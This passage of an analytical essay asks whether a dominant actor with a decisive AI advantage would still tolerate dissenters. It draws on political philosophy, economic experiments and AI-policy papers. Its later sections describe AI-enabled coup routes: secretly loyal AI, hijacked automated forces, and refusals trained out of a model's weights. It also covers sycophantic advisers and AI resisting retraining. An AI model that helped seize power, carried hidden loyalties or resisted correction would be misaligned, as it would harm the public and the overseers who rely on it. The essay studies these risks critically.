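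Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had more lasting success by teaching humility itself. Their AI explained the idea to participants, then asked how it applied to their own lives. Compared with a control group, participants' scores on a humility questionnaire rose by about 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and the gain persisted after two weeks. But people who have just had a lesson in humility know which answers sound humble, and the researchers did not measure whether participants treated their opponents any differently.

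Disagreement may also backfire on people with extreme views, who most need it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that such people held their views more firmly when a chatbot disagreed with them, although this part of the study was exploratory.

Very flattering models probably make people somewhat surer of their political and moral views, while ordinary ones often do not. None of these effects looks large enough to raise a typical person's confidence from 70% to 90%, but a ruler who is already 79% confident would need only a small increase.

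The subjects of these experiments were also ordinary people, whose friends and relatives contradict them. Mill observed that "absolute princes" are usually completely confident in their opinions on nearly every subject, because they are used to deference. A dominant actor's subordinates have reason to keep their objections to themselves, and other people suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. It can also choose how its AI advisers behave. An actor that nobody can contradict may need an adviser that challenges it, but when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of AI, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People do not want unlimited flattery, however, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment slightly preferred the ordinary chatbot to the more sycophantic one.

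### If the confidence were deserved

An adviser can also make people more confident by teaching them something. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate and more confident on tasks with a correct answer. People also became more confident on tasks that depended on personal values, but there was no correct answer to check them against.

An overconfident ruler can do more harm than good by suppressing doctrines he believes are false. Suppose he is 90% sure that each of ten doctrines is an error, and suppresses them all. Count each error suppressed as a gain of 1 and each truth suppressed as a loss of 4. If he is right about nine of them, he gains 9 and loses 4. If he is equally sure only because his adviser has flattered him, and is right about seven, he gains 7 and loses 12.

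AI might one day supply moral knowledge. A ruler who had it could be rightly confident that some doctrine was false, and Castellio's argument would no longer protect the people who believed it. Bayle's still would, because it never depended on the ruler's doubts. Mill would ask how the ruler knew that the AI was right. In his view, we are entitled to rely on a belief only while everyone remains invited to try to prove it wrong. A ruler who silenced the critics would no longer be entitled to rely on what the AI had told him, even if all of it was true.

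Mill also argued for tolerating dissent when the accepted opinion is true. If nobody may challenge that opinion, he thought, people forget the reasons for it and hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They then give it up at the first plausible objection, or keep it as one more superstition. A population that took its morality from an AI, without being able to say why the AI was right, would fit this description.

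Mill made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side and students can learn the proofs without meeting anyone who denies them. If moral knowledge turned out to be like that, his argument would lose most of its force. Even if it did not, the argument protects debate more than it protects dissenters. Mill expected fewer questions to be disputed as knowledge grew, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. AI could probably fill that role very well. Mill also thought that people should hear objections from those who really believe them, but a ruler who was satisfied with artificial opponents would have no reason, on this argument, to tolerate real ones.

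## Reasons for restraint that need no threat

Several philosophers think that a ruler has good reason to leave dissenters alone even if he is certain they are wrong, does not fear them and has no use for them as critics. These philosophers first have to explain how it can be right to permit what one thinks is wrong.

### Putting up with a wrong

The English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in *Toleration: An Impossible Virtue?* (1996) that toleration "is required only for the intolerable". People need it when one group thinks another is blasphemously wrong, and perhaps also thinks that the other group's elders are keeping the young from the truth. These are also the cases where it is hardest to see why the first group should hold back. A tolerant person therefore seems to think both that a practice is thoroughly bad and that there is some good in letting it flourish.

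Williams thinks the contradiction disappears because the tolerant person can value the believer's freedom to run his own life rather than the survival of his belief. She then simply has two values that conflict. Newey agrees that reasons often conflict. Someone can think, without contradicting herself, that the burqa represents the oppression of women and that a ban would interfere with religious freedom.

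This removes the logical problem, but the reason for restraint still has to outweigh the objection. *How Far Can Tolerance Go?* points out that restricting someone's liberty often seems a minor wrong compared with the things we judge intolerable. Nobody thinks a murderer's freedom outweighs the murder. A persecutor who thinks heresy worse than murder will reason the same way, so the appeal to freedom is least likely to persuade the people who most need convincing.

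The political theorist John Horton raises a different difficulty with the example of a racist who restrains himself on moral grounds. The racist's restraint is better than discrimination, but praising him for tolerance seems to treat his hatred as acceptable. Horton concludes that restraint is not always a virtue, even in someone who sincerely thinks his objection justified. The racist is tolerant in the wide sense used here, and the people he hates are safer for it, but it would be better if he lost his prejudice. The Israeli philosopher David Heyd suggests that restraint may lead him to lose it. Heyd argues that if the racist holds back because he has come to see these people as deserving respect, he will find it hard to go on despising them.

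### Tolerating the intolerant

A second puzzle comes from a note in the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). "Unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance", he wrote, because the intolerant will destroy a society that refuses to defend itself. Popper thought it would be "most unwise" to silence intolerant philosophies as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he wanted society to keep the right to use force, since the intolerant might forbid their followers to listen to arguments and teach them to reply with fists or pistols.

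People of very different politics now quote Popper's note in favour of censorship. In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objects that they confuse violent intolerance, which no society can put up with for long, with holding or expressing hostile views. He adds that many democracies have become much less prejudiced over the past fifty years while leaving bigots fairly free to speak. His reading of Popper is a little too mild, because Popper also writes in the note that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law". Newey denies that there is a paradox, because he thinks a practice can limit itself without defeating itself.

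Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, because people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. But this does not entitle others to suppress the sect, because any citizen can object when someone loses equal liberty without sufficient reason. Tolerant citizens may restrict the sect only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and free institutions are in danger.

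Rawls also restricts what counts as evidence of danger. The damage to public order must be reasonably certain or imminent, and the evidence for it must be of a kind that everyone can accept. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, argued that if rulers may execute forgers, they may certainly execute heretics, since corrupting the faith is worse than corrupting the currency. This argument fails Rawls's test because it depends on the dogma that faith is the life of the soul.

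Rawls expected an intolerant sect to become tolerant under just institutions, unless it started out very strong or grew too fast. He hoped a truce would grow into a principle in much the same way. He admitted that philosophy alone could not settle what to do about a sect that was too strong.

On this account, the stronger the tolerant side is, the less it may suppress. A shaky republic may have good grounds for banning a party with a private army. An actor with a decisive advantage has no such grounds of its own, because no sect could endanger it or any institution it chose to protect. It cannot consistently claim both that its lead is unassailable and that a few thousand zealots threaten it. It may still have to protect other people from them, since Rawls would let a government force the intolerant to respect the liberty of others. If two sects each want to destroy the other, a stronger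 power can keep them apart without closing either's churches.

A sect's treatment of its own members is harder to judge. Rawls would let associations discipline their members, as long as those members have "a real choice" about whether to stay. A sect that imprisons people for leaving therefore gives an outside power a reason to step in, even if it threatens nobody else.

But a person can be legally free to change religion and still have little real choice. The Hutterites are a Christian group that holds all property in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony had expelled some men after they joined another church, and the men claimed a share of the assets they had worked to build up. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing, so they lost everything they had by changing their religion.

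A secure actor could often solve this problem without interfering in the sect's worship, for example by giving money and housing to people who leave. Children are a harder case because they cannot easily leave and their upbringing affects whether they will ever want to. A protector who treated every strict upbringing as captivity could justify abolishing most traditional religions. This exception is probably the most likely way for a well-meaning actor that fears nobody to return to persecution.

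### Owing people an explanation

Rawls sets his limit on the assumption that everyone is entitled to equal liberty. Forst defends that assumption by arguing that people have a right to justification, so those who use force on others owe them reasons that satisfy two conditions. The first is reciprocity, which means that nobody may claim a right he denies to others, or assume that they share his values. The second is generality, which means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the reasons. A Catholic who wants to ban Lutheran worship, but would not accept a Lutheran ban on Catholic worship, fails the first condition.

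A persecutor can reply that he makes no exception for himself. His rule is that everyone should obey God and accept the truth, and he would want others to correct him if he strayed from it. Rawls grants that this rule is perfectly general, but answers that God's right to obedience gives no person or institution the authority to interpret God's will for everyone else. Forst could answer similarly that others can reasonably reject the persecutor's interpretation.

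These answers convince only a ruler who already regards his subjects as his equals in judging such matters, and the persecutor denies that they are. Having a right to justification also doesn't make a powerful actor listen. Hume thought that creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment could have no claim to justice. Forst would say that Hume confused being owed a reason with being able to force someone to give one. Forst has the stronger argument about morality, but the weaker side's safety then depends on how firmly the stronger side believes in the principle.

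Williams tried to rely on a less demanding idea. In *Toleration, a Political or Moral Question?*, he argues that political authority has to be more than power, so those who claim it must have something to say to each person they constrain. The Spartans had nothing to say to the helots, whom they had subjugated, and consistently treated them as enemies. A ruler can see the difference between governing people and occupying their country without believing in liberal equality.

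This protects dissenters from terror better than from censorship. Williams accepted that medieval kingdoms could meet his demand, though they allowed little religious freedom. His posthumous *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) adds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power being justified produced that acceptance by coercion. An actor that forced its subjects to listen to persuasive machines until they welcomed its rule could not cite their welcome as proof of its legitimacy.

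In *The Difficulty of Tolerance*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon begins with a relationship that people have reason to want. He says that tolerance means accepting others as equally entitled to shape what society becomes, both by voting and through what he calls informal politics, which includes setting an example and winning others over to a way of life. He finds this frightening. He is not religious and would be very unhappy if nearly everyone around him became devout, even if the law still protected his right not to worship.

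In return, he gets to live among fellow citizens whose shared membership in society goes deeper than their disagreements. Without tolerance, he thinks, they would be rival groups fighting over the same territory. His best example is a parent whose children grow up wanting a different kind of society. If only people who agree with the parent may help to shape society, the children lose their place in it too.

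None of this depends on the dissenters being dangerous. Even a ruler whom nobody could overthrow has a reason to tolerate them, because his own daughter might join them. But Scanlon says that his argument concerns people who belong to the same political society. It gives a dominant state little reason to tolerate a foreign regime, or a company to tolerate people who are only its customers. It also assumes that the stronger side would regret being estranged from the weaker, and the Spartans seem not to have regretted their estrangement from the helots.

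### A life chosen from within

Many liberals ground toleration in autonomy, a person's control over her own life. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that a good life has to be led from the inside, according to one's own beliefs about what is worth doing, and that people must be free to revise those beliefs. If this is right, a ruler who forces people to worship does not improve their lives, even if his religion is true. An actor that wanted to benefit the people it had power over would then have a reason for restraint that did not depend on their strength.

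Joseph Raz, an Israeli legal philosopher, gave a more qualified defence in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought autonomy valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so a government has no reason to keep worthless options available for their own sake. He still opposed coercing people who harm nobody, because coercion treats them with disrespect and is indiscriminate. Prison, for example, takes away nearly all of a person's choices to remove one. This second objection depends on the means a government has. If it could remove one bad option without changing anything else in a person's life, only the disrespect would count against doing so.

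Williams mainly objects that the people liberals most need to tolerate are unlikely to value autonomy. A liberal who appeals to it gives them no reason to be tolerant in return, and they may see liberalism as one more sect. They may also notice that liberal societies weaken traditional faiths without banning them. Liberals care greatly about the difference between coercing believers and letting their way of life decay, but a believer may care more about the result.

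Williams also doubts that respect for autonomy leaves room for real disapproval. Neighbours who shun a heretic may change his mind through loneliness rather than reasoning, which seems to violate his autonomy. But if tolerant people may use only rational argument, their disapproval becomes so weak that it hardly seems to need restraining.

For a dominant actor, it matters less whether the weaker side shares its values. Its own belief in autonomy can keep it from banning a monastery, even if the monks think autonomy is a delusion. The greater risk is that this belief leads it to interfere. Under the Ottoman Empire's millet system, Christian and Jewish communities governed themselves, but their leaders could suppress dissent among their members. Kymlicka thinks this kind of toleration sacrifices individuals to groups, though according to Heyd's summary, he also warns against forcing liberal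 rules on groups that reject them.

The Israeli philosopher Moshe Halbertal goes further than Kymlicka, arguing that people can be free without being able to choose rationally among ultimate aims. Orthodox Jewish schools and the schools of the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, both teach children a definite way of life, and he sees no intolerance in this that would justify public interference. An actor determined to make everybody autonomous would have to reform both, and would be coercing people for their own good, as Augustine did.

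### Many goods, and the trouble with a kind master

Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, offers a reason for restraint that does not put autonomy above everything else. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that real human goods conflict and that no common scale can rank them all. A life of prayer and a life of political action may both be worth living, but nobody can fully live both. Someone who believes this has a reason to spare other ways of life even after defeating the people who live them, because ending those ways of life would destroy something good that his own cannot replace.

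But if goods have no fixed ranking, liberty is not guaranteed to come first. A ruler might understand exactly what he was destroying and still choose piety or order. Berlin acknowledged in later interviews that pluralism does not logically lead to liberalism. John Gray drew on similar ideas when he recommended that rival ways of life settle for peace.

Many religious people cannot accept Berlin's premise, either. Avishai Margalit, another Israeli philosopher, argues that a religion based on revealed truths needed for salvation cannot see value in a religion that contradicts them. Pluralism works best for people who find other lives alien or distasteful but still see some good in them, and it does not protect a practice in which the stronger side sees no good.

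The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people would still not be free if one of these reasons persuaded a powerful actor to leave them alone. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master may do what he likes all day, but only with the master's permission, so he has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her but has the legal power to stop her from doing almost anything.

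Pettit's idea explains why it bothered Mirabeau that a government that tolerates can always stop. On this view, the remedy has to be a check that does not depend on the master's good character, such as a law he cannot break without being punished. To free people, a dominant actor would have to give up some of its power over them, not merely value their freedom more.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the probability of interference matters. Almost any group of citizens could in principle combine to oppress someone, and if that possibility were enough for domination, nobody would ever be free. They think a master who is almost certain never to interfere takes away very little freedom. This is a serious objection to Pettit's theory in ordinary societies, where such a group would be hard to organise. It is weaker when a single actor could interfere tomorrow without anyone's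 help, especially as outsiders would find it hard to estimate how likely that was. Still, living under a kind master is much better than living under a cruel one, and describing people in both situations as unfree, without also accounting for that difference, would leave out most of what they care about.

### What people do when nobody can hit back

Economists have studied a simple version of this situation. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, both get nothing. In a dictator game, the second player has to take whatever the first one gives. Comparing the two games should show how much of people's generosity depends on fear of the other side's reaction.

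Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined ultimatum games from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders rejected about 16% of offers. Engel (2011) combined 616 dictator-game treatments and found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half, and 5% gave everything.

At face value, about 70% of the generosity remains when the threat is removed. That figure is probably too high, because the two analyses cover different people playing under different conditions. Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994), who ran both games with comparable groups, found a larger drop. Generosity also depends on being watched. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) made sure that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what, nearly two-thirds of dictators gave nothing.

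Giving is also not much like toleration, which means not taking something away. John List (2007) tested restraint from taking more directly. In his basic version, both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 that he could share. In other versions, the dictator could also take some of the other player's money, and in one of these both players had first worked for their money.

| What dictators could do | Share who gave anything |
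|---|---|
| Give only | 71% |
| Give, or take up to $1 | 35% |
| Give, or take up to $5 | 10% |
| Give, or take up to $5, when both had earned their money | 6% |

Many of the people who gave in the basic version evidently did so because giving was the only decent-looking option. Once they could take up to $5, most of them took something. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found that generosity fell when dictators could take money.

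The version with earned money is the closest to toleration. Hardly anyone gave, but about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, though they could have taken a stranger's wages without risking retaliation. They seem to have followed a rule about what belonged to whom rather than acted on a general wish to be kind. In the terms used earlier, *c* was close to zero, and for most dictators something other than fear still outweighed a gain of a few dollars.

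Sharing money in a dictator game is very different from tolerating opposed values. The sums were small, the game lasted only minutes, and the dictators had to follow the experimenters' rules. They also had no objection to the people they were paired with. When Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood (2015) told American players which party their partner supported, the players gave less to supporters of the other party, though party labels are a poor proxy for heresy.

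The motives differ too. A dictator who takes a stranger's wages knows he is being selfish, so his conscience favors restraint. A persecutor may think that closing a heretical church is his duty and leaving it open would be selfish. People who would never steal from Lutherans may still feel obliged to save Lutheran children from hell. The experiments therefore give good evidence that many people restrain their greed when nobody can punish them, but almost none about whether they would hold back from enforcing their convictions.

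## What a decisive AI-enabled advantage would remove, and what would remain

Anyone who wants to suppress a rival has usually had to worry about retaliation, defeat, helpers who might refuse, and the expense of finding dissenters. AI could weaken all four of these reasons to tolerate rivals, though not necessarily at the same time.

### Rivals who can hit back

To gain a decisive advantage over other great powers, a state would need a way to counter their nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) discuss whether superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could provide one. They think it would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it went too far. It would also have to undermine rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

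That second condition is very demanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 200 warheads and that its attacker has a 99% chance of destroying or intercepting each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 13% chance of stopping them all. That rises to about 82% if the chance for each warhead is 99.9%, and to about 98% if it is 99.99%. In reality, one failure could let many warheads through, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that anyone could meet this condition.

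Hijacking a rival's weapons might be easier than shooting them down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack can disable a country's military power or give the attacker control of it. The more of its forces a country automates, the more of them an attacker could hijack.

Uncertainty about who would win is a separate reason for restraint, and it could disappear first. In the threshold model, doubt about winning was enough to hold some actors back. Better intelligence and simulated wars could reduce that doubt. But actors respond to the odds they believe in, so a confident but mistaken forecast would remove their restraint just as an accurate one would. The first state with a new kind of AI weapon would be relying on predictions about a kind of war nobody had fought.

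### People who may refuse

The number of helpers a ruler needs has depended partly on the weapons available. Morgan MacInnes and colleagues trace this in *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024). Bronze was scarce, so a small elite could own the weapons that mattered and rule everyone else. Iron weapons were easier to produce in quantity, so rulers needed large groups of people to fight for them. Armoured horsemen shifted power back to an elite, until mass-produced firearms made large armies important again.

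Being needed gives people bargaining power, but it does not always bring them toleration. Stalin needed an enormous army in the Second World War. After years of persecuting the Orthodox Church, he let it elect a patriarch in 1943, but in 1944 he deported the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars.

Helpers can also refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that automated armies could make coups more likely. The plotters might be foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the systems, or leaders who already hold office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal only to him. Someone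 could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people rely on. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

Copies of one AI model would also be a weaker check than the same number of people, even if the model might refuse. Suppose that a plot needs 100 officers and that each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is less than a 1% chance that nobody refuses. If 100 copies of a model with the same 5% chance of refusing took their place, the copies would tend to decide alike, so the plotters would have close to a 95% chance of getting everything they need. But if the model did refuse, nearly every copy would, which would help the victims.

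People could lose this role without anyone plotting to take it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will keep choosing AI because it is faster and perhaps cheaper, and because turning it down would look irresponsible. Military operations could then become too complex for people to oversee. The paper asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can leave room for the kind of disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a false alarm although his computers showed American missiles on the way. The paper suggests that each country might do well to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their forces.

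Rulers need workers as well as soldiers. A minority as skilled as Prussia's French Protestants would have less to offer a ruler whose AI could do the same work more cheaply.

### The price of watching everyone

Dissenters have often survived because nobody could find them. Japan banned Christianity in 1614, but hidden communities near Nagasaki kept their faith, and in 1865 some revealed themselves to a French priest.

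Watching a population used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers, but it still could not listen to everybody. Suppose that a person speaks 16,000 words a day and that AI can read a million words for 15 cents. Reading everything that person says would cost about 88 cents a year, or about $14 million a year for a country of 16 million people. The price is invented, and the total leaves out the cost of microphones and police, but the estimate suggests that a shortage of listeners would no longer protect anyone from surveillance.

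Cheap surveillance would also make it harder for citizens to defend one another. A ruler who saw them organising could arrest the first few before anyone else heard about it. The ruler could also pick out dissenters precisely, so bystanders would have less reason to fear being next.

A decisive AI-enabled advantage could remove unfounded fear as a motive for persecution. Many English Protestants in the 1670s believed that Catholics were plotting to kill the king. A government that wanted to know the truth and could see that there was no plot would have had less reason to fear them.

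### Whether respect for others would outlast the balance

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that people have reasons for restraint that do not depend on the other side's strength. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would take people apart for their atoms. Carlsmith thinks that decent people not only want to make different things than Clippy does, but also give other people's preferences some weight for their own sake. That weight is *v* in the earlier sum.

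Carlsmith imagines someone who wakes up among peaceful aliens that use everything they have to make paperclips. He thinks this person should mostly leave the aliens alone, even if the person could take over and put their resources to better use. He uses "meddling preferences" to mean preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs. A liberal may have many of these, but she doesn't act on them just because she has the power to. Carlsmith makes exceptions for cruelty. Nobody may torture children, even at home, and he would extend this protection to AI systems that can suffer.

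The argument appeals to intuitions that readers with a liberal upbringing are likely to share, so it is weak evidence of how common such restraint is. The experiments in which most people left a stranger's wages alone give the argument some support.

Carlsmith also accepts that "our hearts have, in fact, been shaped by power". Respecting boundaries helped people of comparable strength cooperate and avoid destructive fights, and he thinks this is a large part of why people came to value it for its own sake. The value could therefore disappear along with the conditions that produced it, though not necessarily at once. Parental love evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but people who adopt children love them too. Similarly, someone who sincerely respected others before gaining a decisive advantage would probably go on respecting them for some time.

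Their successors are a bigger concern. They would grow up without ever having to compromise with an equal, and they would face no consequences if they stopped respecting anyone else. People seem to learn support for democracy mainly from their own experience. If the same is true of toleration, support for it could fade within a generation or two.

Respect for boundaries also doesn't guarantee a good future. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding sect of human paperclip-lovers that gains dominance honestly. It never harms anyone, and everyone else keeps a comfortable place to live, but it turns most of the future's resources into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different wrong from invasion or murder. A tolerated minority in such a world would be safe but would have very little influence over what happened next.

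### When leaving others alone costs almost nothing

There is also a hopeful argument that a little goodwill would be enough, because a very rich and secure actor would lose almost nothing by leaving others alone. *The value of moral diversity*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls people "easygoers" if they want a good life nearby and care little about what happens to resources far away. Suppose an easygoer needs 100 units of resources to have everything he wants, controls 1,000, and could take one more from a weak minority. The extra unit is worth nothing to him, so even the slightest concern for the minority is enough to stop him.

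How far this argument goes depends on what the actor wants.

| What the actor wants | How wealth and security affect its gain from suppression |
|---|---|
| Safety from the minority | The gain falls, if the actor believes that it is safe |
| Enough resources for a good life | The gain falls to almost nothing |
| As many resources as possible | The minority's share is still worth taking |
| A world without the minority's beliefs | The gain stays, and suppression becomes cheaper |

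Abundance would probably have prevented some persecutions, since Roman emperors feared their religious rivals and medieval rulers wanted Jewish money. But wealth does not remove an objection to what other people believe or do. A shortage of land was not the reason Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes. The hopeful argument therefore gives us better grounds for ruling out robbery than for ruling out religious persecution.

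Wealth can still help with some objections to heretics. A person who only wants them out of his town can pay for them to live comfortably somewhere else, and a very rich actor could do this for whole populations. That would not satisfy an actor who wants to save the heretics' souls and believes they will be damned wherever they live.

Forethought also warns that easygoers may come to want more as they think harder about their values or as new technology gives them ways to enjoy vast resources.

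### How many people should hold power

Most of Forethought's essay is about how many people should share power if the future is to go well. In its simplest model, a few people are strongly committed to the correct moral view, a few rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, and everyone else is easygoing. The first two groups divide resources between them, and the value of the future is the share that goes to the committed people. If nobody is committed, the value is zero.

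Suppose, as in Forethought's example, that one person in 10,000 is committed and one in 10,000 is a rival. With *N* randomly chosen people in power, the expected value is then about

½ × (1 − 0.9998^*N*).

A similar calculation applies to toleration. Quakers could go to Rhode Island and French Protestants to Prussia because power was divided and at least one government was willing to take each group. If each of *N* powerholders has a hypothetical 5% chance of being willing to shelter a hated minority, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95^*N*.

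| People in power | Expected value in Forethought's model | Chance that someone shelters the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 43% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | nearly 100% |

Both columns treat powerholders as if they differed as much as people picked at random. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so the real chances would be lower. The minority would also need to be able to leave, and its new protector would need the strength to keep it safe.

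Forethought adds that powerful people who disagree can correct one another, while a lone dictator might hear only from flatterers. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred.

Having more powerholders also helps when they all care a little about the same thing. Suppose each powerholder thinks a unit spent on protecting a minority is worth a thousandth of a unit spent on his own projects. None of them will fund protection on his own. But if 2,000 of them agree to give one unit each, each gets protection he values at two units. If 2,000 powerholders each dislike the minority slightly, they could strike an equally good bargain to suppress it.

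Forethought estimates that, on these considerations, between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best. It thinks the true figure is probably higher because concentrated power is also unfair and tends to attract bad people. The estimate depends heavily on guesses about how rare each type is. It is more certain that a takeover by a handful of people would be much worse than a gradual rise in inequality that still left many people with power.

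### Tools that keep power dispersed

Some technologists want to stop any one actor from getting so far ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation. Encryption is the model case, because a computer can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second and an attacker could not decrypt it in centuries. Fast vaccine production would make people harder to threaten with disease, home solar power would make their electricity harder to cut off, and AI they could run privately would make them less dependent on a company or government.

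These tools would preserve some of the weaker side's power instead of relying on the stronger side's values, but they have limits. Encryption doesn't protect anyone from a microphone in the room or a drone outside. The most capable AI also needs enormous data centres, which only a few companies and states can afford. A community that produces its own food and energy is hard to starve into obedience, but it may also be less valuable to the powerful, who would then lose little by destroying it.

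Dispersing power also gives more people the means to do great harm. If one powerholder in 100,000 would destroy everything given the chance, the probability of at least one such person is about 10% among 10,000 powerholders and nearly 100% among a million. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage alone, but if one person could, governments would have a strong argument for controlling everybody.

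### Promises made in advance

Carlsmith expects that AI systems and people may have comparable power during some crucial stages of AI development. If human rivals are also evenly matched then, they could use that time to agree on limits, but the agreement would have to hold after they were no longer evenly matched.

Spending money to show good intentions would not help much. Suppose avoiding a war now is worth 40 to a state that means to show restraint and 100 to a state that plans to dominate everyone later. The aggressive state will pay any price the restrained one would, so paying would not show which kind of state it is. Patell and Guest prefer a deposit that a state forfeits if it breaks its word. In this example, the deposit would have to be worth more than the extra 60 that domination brings, and somebody would have to hold it where the dominant state could not take it back.

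A treaty is more likely to hold if it prevents the advantage from arising. Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race if it is confident that the others are holding back too. Inspections could provide that confidence, and the other states could punish a cheat while they were still strong enough. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but that looks doubtful now that companies develop their most capable models for ordinary customers. Patell and Guest add that inspectors would have to check for secret systems as well as known ones, which might mean tracking most of a country's computing power.

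Governments could also share control of the most powerful AI. Each might hold a digital key that the system needs to run, much as Catholics and Protestants each had a veto in the Imperial Diet. This works as long as every keyholder can stop the system, but a country with the data centres on its soil might get around the others by copying the model or building another. Sharing control matters within countries too. Katzke and Futerman expect a successful superintelligence project to give its controllers more power than democratic checks could contain.

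Another approach is to build the refusal into the AI. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly.

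This commitment could in principle outlast everyone else's ability to enforce it, because the refusals would come from the dominant actor's own tools. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. Anthropic also tells Claude, with good reason, not to resist retraining, since an AI that did resist would be very dangerous if its values turned out to be wrong. Refusals therefore protect the public much better against a model's users than against its owner.

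Even if an AI refuses to seize power, its owner could also use it to help design a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to pass its limits on to the next, but they warn that a technique for making AI behaviour permanent could just as easily make bad principles permanent. An AI that will not attack a foreign country may still do research that leads to a new weapon.

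Once an actor has a decisive advantage over everyone else, no outsider can hold it to its promises. Enforcement would have to come from employees, officials or AI systems inside it that could still refuse. A model's refusals would be harder to remove if its owner needed the agreement of several independent groups to retrain it. That rule would have to be in place early, while the owner still had reason to accept it.

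### How likely a decisive lead looks in late 2026

The United States still leads in AI, but public rankings do not show a decisive lead over China. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, so holding back any single Chinese company would not secure the American lead.

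Rankings also change quickly. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, after American companies released new models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Chinese companies face American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model to imitate a competitor's).

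A nine-month lead might matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year. A nine-month lead then makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If the leader's AI makes progress ten times faster, the leader can fit seven and a half years of progress into nine months and multiply its capability by about 180 before its rival begins to speed up. Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate that much, or whether such a lead would produce military power. Rankings are of little use for predicting this, because they compare models that companies have already released.

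Even a brief lead could have permanent effects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country or company could use a temporary advantage to claim new sources of power, file huge numbers of patents or shape international rules in its favour. Rivals are already uneasy, and in September China's minister of state security warned that hostile forces could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. He named Claude and GPT when discussing cyber-attacks.

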